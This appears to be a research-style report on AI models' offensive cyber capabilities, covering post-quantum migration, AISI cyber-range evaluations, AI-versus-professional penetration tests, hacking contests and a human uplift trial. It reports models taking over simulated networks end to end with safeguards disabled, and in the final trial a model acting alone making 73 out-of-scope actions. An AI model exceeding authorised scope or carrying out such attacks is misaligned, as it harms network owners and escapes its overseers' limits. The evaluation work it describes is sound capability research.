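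The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which is a good reason to migrate before an attack exists. If somebody copies an encrypted medical record in 2026 and it must stay private for 20 years, an attack that becomes practical in 2040 will expose it, even if the hospital changed its encryption in 2028. Signatures are different because forging one is useful only while somebody still trusts the old scheme.

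Governments were already speeding up their move to post-quantum cryptography before December. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, accelerated the federal migration, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) set out to implement the order two days later. Press accounts differ on the deadlines. Otto says the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin say agencies have until 2035 to finish, but that the most important systems must change how they set up keys by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) says American and British authorities are both aiming for the start of 2031. Soghoian reports that NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

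Moving quickly is risky too, because a hasty change can take down important systems. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade, when organisations prepared their computers for dates after 1999, but without the years of planning and testing. The replacements are also less tested than the algorithms they replace. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The lattice papers had just made Anthropic slightly less confident in two of them over the long run.

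CIRG nevertheless recommends continuing the transition to the new algorithms. A quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires, so delaying would leave people with weaker protection. To guard against unexpected weaknesses in the new algorithms, CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Connections that use ML-KEM typically already pair it with an older algorithm. CIRG also advises using the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that algorithms can be replaced quickly.

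Green argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptography, because the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms and could still choose among candidates. HAWK supports his argument, since the model found the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK. The algorithms in the December statement, however, are already in use and will take years to replace.

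## Can models carry an attack through a whole network?

The best models can take over a simulated company network from start to finish without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to do this in AISI's tests, on a small and weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed attempt on a better-protected network, whose designers had not deliberately left a way through. No security team tried to stop the models in any of these tests.

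### Why linking the steps is harder than doing them

A model can be good at every step of an attack and still rarely complete it. In a hypothetical attack, for example, the model might have to complete 32 steps in order, with an 80% chance of success on each try at a step.

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
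| 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% |

The model completes fewer than one attack in a thousand when it gets one try per step, but about three in four when it gets three, even though each try is no more likely to work. A good agent therefore needs to be able to recover from failure as well as do each step.

Recovery is difficult when the model doesn't detect the failure. If it wrongly rules out a machine as worthless early on, the error may not show until hours later, when it has nowhere else to go in the network. By then its plan depends on the mistake, and it may keep trying variations of the plan instead of rechecking the machine. The table doesn't account for this problem because it treats each attempt as independent.

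The model also has to keep track of what it has learned. A password found on one machine may be useful only on another that the model reaches much later. A long attempt can use 100 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window, so the model works partly from notes or summaries and effectively loses any detail they leave out.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate skills and on whole attacks. The model solved 20 of 22 skill challenges at least once. In scenarios that required a whole attack, including recovery from failures along the way, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of test, because the first counts a challenge as solved after one success and the second is an average success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on the whole-attack scenarios, so models are getting better at linking steps.

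### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. Its designers deliberately left a route through it. An expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack, by AISI's higher estimate. The table gives results for this range and two others.

| Range | Model | Attempts that finished |
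|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

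In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the next best model, ten attempts each at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview's three successful attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally hard, a model that finished three attempts in ten would average only about 12 steps in the other seven. So the later steps are probably harder than the early ones, although some attempts may have run out of tokens.

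In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six out of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement over the earlier version may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better almost one time in five.

Results on the Cooling Tower range are better evidence that the newer version had improved. The range simulates an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a factory or power station. The April version never got past the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The May version completed the range in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, no other model had done so.

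The consultancy Booz Allen has also tested models on industrial systems, in its own isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). In one case, a model started with the edge of the network already compromised and reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so its results deserve more caution than AISI's.

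OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones as 3 of 10, the same as the April version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### How much does a larger computing budget help?

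AISI stopped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. Larger limits had improved results in AISI's earlier experiments.

Weaker models benefit much less from extra tokens. The Decoder reports that in AISI's results, GPT-4o stopped improving early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber made rapid progress beyond a million tokens. This is probably because strong models use the extra tokens to try new ideas, while weak ones repeat their mistakes. Lee and Brumley drew a similar conclusion from their exploit tests.

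Some of the evidence for large token budgets comes from very few attempts. AISI ran 15 attempts each with Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 at up to 10 million tokens, but only five each at up to 100 million. One unusually good attempt among five can raise the average considerably. The results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are more reliable because each had ten attempts at the full budget.

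A model that fails on a range might therefore succeed for an attacker willing to spend more than AISI did. On a real network, however, a longer attempt gives defenders more time and chances to notice it.

### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with input from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

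The most important difference from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a route through the network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers worked through the likely threats, and the network had a security design review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that experts carried out the review. Models still found a way through, so the designers and reviewers had not closed every route. But reviewing a design is less demanding than attacking the finished network, and only an attack by skilled people could show whether they would have found the same weaknesses.

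GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth attempt short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use.

The median cost of a successful attempt was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 61% less than the $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but it was not typical. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, $168 would pay for a little over an hour of a specialist's time. A person is very unlikely to be able to attack an unfamiliar network of this kind in an hour, so the model is almost certainly cheaper, even though there is no human timing to compare it with.

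Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building the range, not attacking it. Some press coverage wrongly claimed that the model had done the same work in five hours.

AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. Zero Energy required a model to work out for itself what the weaknesses were, whereas on The Last Ones a model could succeed by recognising familiar kinds of weakness and exploiting them in the right order.

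### The head start

When setting up Zero Energy, AISI accidentally gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The results therefore show that the models can move through the network and reach the goal, but are not good evidence that they can break in from outside.

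Two facts make the error less important. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same extra access and failed every attempt, so the access alone was not enough. Real attackers also often get their first foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, which this range was not designed to test. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it.

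AISI's conclusion about The Last Ones has a similar limit. In April, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems "where access to a network has been gained".

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is hard to interpret too. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The gap between 0 and 23 successes is still too large to be luck, but it may exaggerate the difference in ability. If models are improving steadily and the range has one very difficult stage, a modest improvement could take them from always failing to always succeeding.

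A model with a perfect score may still fail sometimes, since one that failed one attempt in ten would have a better than one in four chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. All 23 successes were on the same network, so they are good evidence that the models can reliably beat Zero Energy but much weaker evidence of how they would do on other networks. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Irregular's scenarios, which suggests that its results vary a lot from one test to another.

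### Eight more networks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider variety of networks. The researchers, at Fudan University in China, built eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total. They also set up 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities to test separately whether models could break in from outside. They ran six AI systems with the same instructions and step limit.

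GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal network tasks. The second figure is probably a share of machines rather than whole networks, since Liu, Dai and colleagues give the benchmark's size as 266, the sum of 110 vulnerabilities and 156 machines. They describe the model as "far from full compromise".

With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the internal networks. The most detailed hints for the internal networks include a map and the published vulnerabilities present. The model still failed more than half of the tasks, which suggests that finding the weaknesses was only part of the difficulty. Liu, Dai and colleagues report that the systems often failed when they had to link several steps and that results varied between attempts.

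These scores look low next to GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones, but the tests differ. AgentCyberRange includes services with no vulnerabilities, and a model can waste time on them. Some of its networks also have active defences. AISI limits a model's effort by counting tokens, while Liu, Dai and colleagues count steps.

The systems also found vulnerabilities that the researchers had not included in the benchmark. One was a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. So models older than Astra could find an unplanned way into software, though they could rarely turn a foothold into control of a whole network.

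AgentCyberRange is public, so other researchers can check the results and run newer models on the same networks, but future models may be trained on the ranges. AISI keeps its own ranges private, which avoids this problem but prevents outsiders from repeating its tests. Liu, Dai and colleagues concluded that current systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That was a fair description of GPT-5.5, but they did not test either Astra model.

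### What if somebody is watching?

Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no staff who monitor the network and respond to an attack. AISI therefore can't say whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The range is also smaller than most company networks, and it has no cloud systems or real users. Its smaller size makes it quicker to explore, but usually means there are fewer ways in.

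The lack of a security team is probably the most important omission, because the models succeed partly by failing and trying again. Suppose the model can retry without limit in the invented 32-step attack, so that it always succeeds on an unwatched network. If defenders watch the network and shut the attack down when they notice a failed try, the model finishes 67% of its attacks when they notice one failure in 20, but only 21% when they notice one in five.

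Nobody knows how often defenders would notice such an attack. AgentCyberRange offers a little evidence because some of its ranges include decoy machines that expose intruders, security software, or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The AI systems got past some of the defences on individual machines, but they also attacked decoys and set off warnings. Still, a real security team may be slower or less attentive than a simulated one, and a five-hour attack could start and finish overnight.

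AISI nevertheless describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than this test required. That is reasonable for unmonitored networks, since the models succeeded every time and AISI did not push them to their limit. But AISI hasn't tested them against a company with a good security team, where they might do worse.

AISI also says the results support OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework for judging dangerous abilities. One criterion is whether a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. Zero Energy is much closer to such a target than The Last Ones was, but a company with valuable secrets would normally also have people watching its network.

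The models' rate of progress is clearer than their exact level of ability. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of a slowdown, though it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. It plans to test other companies' models on the range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

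## How do models compare with skilled practitioners on the same task?

AI systems now beat most people who attempt the same security tasks, usually in less time, but the strongest people have still done better in most direct comparisons. In 2025, one AI system outscored nine of ten professionals on a live university network. That November, the best AI-assisted team in a large contest solved 32 of 36 challenges, while a human team solved all 36. Most of these comparisons used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so they probably understate what AI can do at the end of 2026.

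### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

The most realistic comparison is a study that Lin and colleagues released in December 2025. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched for vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. The professionals and agents all had the same access as a student. The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000 for about ten hours of work, spread over up to four days.

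One of the agents was ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built. It divides the work among sub-agents, up to eight at once in this test, and checks their findings before submitting them. One version used only GPT-5, and the other a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

The score adds up the technical complexity ($TC$) and severity ($W$) of each vulnerability:

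$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(TC_i+W_i)$$

Severity is worth from 1 point for an informative finding to 8 points for a critical flaw. Complexity is the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who confirms a flaw without exploiting it loses a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. Suppose a critical flaw is worth 3 points for detection and 5 for exploitation. Exploiting it earns 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 points, and only confirming it earns 3 − 1 + 8 = 10.

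The table gives nine of the 15 entrants that scored.

| Place | Entrant | Valid reports | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
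| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional (lowest score) | 3 of 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 10.6 | 13 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled during reconnaissance.

The better version of ARTEMIS would have done about as well under other scoring rules. It came second on severity alone, and third on both complexity and the number of valid reports. But it led the next professional by only 5.2 points, less than the severity points for one critical flaw. The professional who beat it had done significant reconnaissance before the test machine was ready, so the winning margin may overstate the human's advantage.

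GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout. On the public Cybench challenges, GPT-5 scored about the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%), so short puzzles evidently don't measure how much a model gains from better organisation on a long job.

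### What the agents cost

Lin and colleagues' abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

Cost per valid report is a fairer comparison. Over the ten scored hours, it was roughly $30 for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS and $66 for the mixed version. The ten professionals submitted 69 valid reports, which cost about $87 each at $60 an hour, or $290 each at the $2,000 per professional that the researchers actually paid. At the $60 rate, the better version of ARTEMIS, the mixed one, was somewhat cheaper than the professionals, but not by the factor of three that the abstract might suggest.

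These figures count all valid reports equally, and the $60 is an average US salary converted to an hourly rate, which leaves out an employer's other costs. The figures also leave out the cost of the researcher who watched every agent session in case something went wrong.

### Where the professionals did better

About 97% of the professionals' reports were valid, compared with 82% for the better version of ARTEMIS and 55% for the other. Some of ARTEMIS's false reports described failed logins as successful, a mistake anybody looking at the screen would have noticed.

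ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggles with graphical pages. Eight of the ten professionals used a graphical page to find a flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same software and moved on. Relying on text also helped it once, on an old server whose page would not load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

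The best professionals tended to use a new finding to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted it immediately and looked elsewhere. ARTEMIS was better at following up several leads at once, because when a scan turned up something interesting, it could send a sub-agent to investigate without interrupting its other work. By contrast, one of the highest-scoring professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

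Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With up to two hours for each level of hint, it found all four at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty is recognising a vulnerability, not exploiting it. This seems right, although even a vague hint reveals that a particular machine has a flaw, and the professionals had to work that out for themselves.

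### How far the result can be trusted

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied too few people for meaningful statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS also had only one scored run, and another run might have ranked several places higher or lower.

Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. With more time, the professionals' habit of going deeper might have helped them, but ARTEMIS might also have kept finding flaws.

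The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. This helped both people and agents, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects estimates of what either could do against an alert organisation. It may have helped ARTEMIS more, if running several investigations at once makes an intruder easier to notice.

### Agents enter hacking contests

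Contests involve many more people, but the tasks are puzzles. In March 2025, Hack The Box and the research group Palisade ran two contests open to AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the results.

The first competition had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, which entrants could solve on their own computers. The organisers had tried to make the challenges hard enough that AI would solve about half, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19 each. The best agent came 20th of 403 registered teams. Some human teams were as fast as the agents, which their members attributed to years of experience with the standard techniques.

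The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder for the agents. The best one solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th of 8,129 registered teams, or roughly the top 10%. But more than half of those teams solved nothing, and among the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge, the agent was in the top 22%. The other three agents solved five challenges or fewer, partly because their builders had not designed them to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

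In early 2025, an agent could beat most of the people who signed up for a contest, but it was far behind the leaders.

### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, the NeuroGrid contest, in November 2025. It published the results in March 2026, so people sometimes describe them as 2026 data. Over 72 hours, teams using AI agents and human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so the contest did not test models working alone.

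Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* shows that 87 of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Among the top teams, AI-assisted teams had a smaller advantage in the share of challenges solved than they did across the whole field, but a larger advantage in speed.

| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate relative to human-only | AI-assisted speed relative to human-only |
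|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Hack The Box got the 3.2 by dividing the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate on each challenge and then averaging these ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that hardly anybody solved. For example, if AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and human teams 50%, the ratio is 1.2. If the rates on a second challenge are 3% and 0.5%, the ratio is 6. The average ratio is then 3.6, even though the AI-assisted teams solve only about 25% more in total. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the actual solve rates were 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

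AI assistance made the largest difference on medium challenges (3.9 times) and a somewhat smaller one on hard challenges (3.0 times). There were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. The best human team solved every challenge, four more than the best AI-assisted team.

Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the gap across the whole field may be because more motivated teams were more likely to use it. This is less likely to explain the gap near the top, where every team was trying hard.

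### When the human teams use AI too

It has become difficult to find a contest with only human competitors to compare models with. Project Nightfall, Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company security teams, let teams register agents alongside their human members. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams did. Agents held 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the correct answers, so the average agent account submitted about 1.6 times as many correct answers as the average human one.

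Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause of the faster pace but does not claim to have isolated its effect, because the challenges and competitors also changed. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* notes that the teams that brought AI agents were the ones that needed help least.

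Codegate, an international contest, was held in Seoul in July 2026. The only entrant that worked without human help was an AI system developed by the South Korean university KAIST and the contest's organisers. It came 18th of 21 in the general division, according to *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026). Most of the other 20 teams were the top finishers in a large online qualifying round, which the AI skipped by invitation. It would have come second among the finalists under 19, who had 12 hours instead of 24.

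김's earlier *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026) reports that the AI was 18th an hour into the contest and seventh by early afternoon. Early placings at Codegate are unreliable because some teams hold back their answers and a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it. Under this scoring, an entrant that quickly solves the easier challenges will lose ground later even if it makes no mistakes.

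유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won. The AI's eighteenth place therefore doesn't show that 17 teams of unaided people beat it, and is better evidence that skilled people directing models outperform an agent working alone. Some organisers have tried to keep contests for unaided people. The Swiss university EPFL, for example, banned language models from the final of its LakeCTF contest, where EPFL (2026) reports that ten teams took part, but a final without AI offers no direct comparison with it.

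The Israeli company Tenzai announced in March 2026 that its agent had outperformed more than 99% of human participants across a set of hacking contests, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026). The six contests had 125,000 participants in all, and the agent cost $5,000 to run, according to OODA Loop's *This startup's AI beat 99% of humans in six elite hacking competitions*. Tenzai sells the system, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A field that large must also include many beginners, and as many as 1,250 people could still have done better than the agent.

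Defending a network against human attackers seems to have been harder. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents in a contest against ten college teams of eight students each. The agents worked with little help from staff and came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). This is a poor result because the students were not professionals, but defending is a different skill from attacking.

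### Tasks that AISI grades by human experience

AISI's 95 graded tasks allow a less direct comparison with people. They are divided into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

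No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It scored about 93% on practitioner tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks. The score on the easier apprentice tasks is probably lower because their budget was 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million.

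In a later comparison, Digital Watch gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, so the first two models probably differed by only three successful attempts, too few to say which is better.

AISI's tiers describe the experience a task calls for, not how often people with that experience succeed. A score of 73% on expert tasks therefore doesn't mean that the model is better than 73% of experts, or that an expert would score 100%. Technical participants in RAND's trial, for example, nearly always failed the harder challenges. Experts might well score below 73% on AISI's hardest tier if they had to attempt all of it within a fixed time.

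### How long a task can a model complete?

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Researchers time people on tasks of different lengths, or estimate the times, then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate. In the usual form, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

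$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and $\beta$ describes how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is three hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 45 minutes. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate. It also isn't a measure of the model's own speed, since a model may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes.

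| Source | Models | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Agents of March 2025 | 50% | About 1 hour |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Lyptus Research | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | About 3 hours |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 80% | Too long to measure reliably |

The rows measure human time in different ways, so they don't form a single series. Petrov and Volkov used the time between a median contestant first opening a challenge and submitting the answer, which could include meals, sleep and work on other challenges. AISI and Lyptus relied on experts, who would usually be faster, so an hour in the first row probably represents less work than an hour in the others.

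In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. In a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its starting length if it doubled every eight months, 4.3 times if it doubled every 5.7 months, and 5.9 times if it doubled every 4.7 months.

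Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did considerably better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. With the limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI imposes to keep models comparable, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

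The trend before these two models is fairly robust. AISI's doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and the research group METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks. AISI doesn't have enough long tasks to measure how far the newest models have got.

### Why the comparisons disagree

How agents compare with skilled practitioners depends largely on how long the contest lasts. Agents do very well in the first hours, when there are easy flaws to find, but the best people catch up on problems that need a new idea or a closer look. Speed may matter most to an attacker who can choose among thousands of companies, because there will usually be an easier target. An attacker who wants the secrets of a particular well-defended company has to be able to solve the harder problems.

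A typical practitioner is also much easier to beat than the best one, especially the best of a large group. NeuroGrid had eight times as many human-only teams as AI-assisted ones. If every team had a 1 in 500 chance of solving all 36 challenges, the chance that at least one team did so would be 85% for the human-only group and 21% for the AI-assisted group. The human-only team's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the best people are better than the best AI-assisted teams. The gap in solve rates across many teams is more informative.

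It is also unclear how many agents should be compared with one person. Lin and colleagues could have run the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS three times for the $600 that ten hours of a professional's time would cost at an average salary. The extra runs would help less the more their findings overlapped. The professionals' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people noticed. Three runs of the same model might keep finding the same vulnerabilities, in which case a varied group of people would have an advantage that a ranking of individuals doesn't show.

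The age of the models probably matters most. ARTEMIS used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and NeuroGrid took place in November 2025. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months after that, they would be nearly seven times longer by December 2026. With a current model, ARTEMIS would very likely score higher than its 2025 versions did, and might beat the professional who came first. Nobody can rerun the same test, because the university fixed the flaws before Lin and colleagues published.

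## How much does access to a model improve a person's results?

Access to a model can greatly improve the results of people who already know how to attack a network. In the best controlled trial so far, penetration testers with a model averaged about two and a half times the score of testers without one and reached the network's internal machines more than four times as often. Findings differ on whether beginners or experts gain more, which seems to depend on how much of the task the model can finish by itself.

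### Forty testers on one network

For the trial, published in November 2026, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them into 20 pairs with similar backgrounds. They randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to a model. Few participants were beginners. The group with a model and the group without one each had only one person in the lowest of four experience categories.

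Each tester worked alone for eight hours on a separate copy of the same network. They knew only the address of an entry point and which parts of the network they had permission to test. The outer zone faced the internet, and testers had to break in through it to reach three internal zones. The assisted group used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as an agent. The other group could not use any language model.

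Experts checked each reported finding against recordings of the work. Findings earned from 1 point (informational) to 8 (critical), and the same finding earned the same points no matter who made it. Two experts independently rated the severity of the 128 distinct findings and agreed on 115. Yu and colleagues also ran the model once on its own, with the same time limit.

| Measure | With the model | Without it | Model alone (one run) |
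|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal machine | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | No |
| Out-of-scope actions, whole group | 505 | 8 | 73 |

High and critical findings account for 78% of the gap in mean scores, so the assisted group did not get its lead by padding reports with trivial findings.

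The means understate the difference between typical testers because one unaided tester scored 158 points, nearly 30% of the unaided group's total. The other 19 averaged about 20 points. The median assisted tester scored more than four times as much as the median unaided tester.

The model seems to have helped most with getting inside. Among the testers who got in, the three unaided ones had findings on an average of 8.0 systems, compared with 7.8 for the 13 assisted ones. But those three were probably among the strongest in their group, so a more typical tester might have needed the model's help after entry too.

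### Could the result be luck?

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted person had both the higher score and more findings. A sign test shows how surprising that would be if the model made no difference. Each pair would then be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way, and 20 pairs could turn out in $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally likely ways. The assisted person wins at least 18 pairs in only 211 of them. Eighteen wins for the unaided side would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the probability:

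$$2\times\frac{\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=2\times\frac{190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.0004$$

Chance alone would give a result this lopsided about 4 times in 10,000. For reaching internal machines, a gap as wide as 13 against 3 would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if we ignore the pairing.

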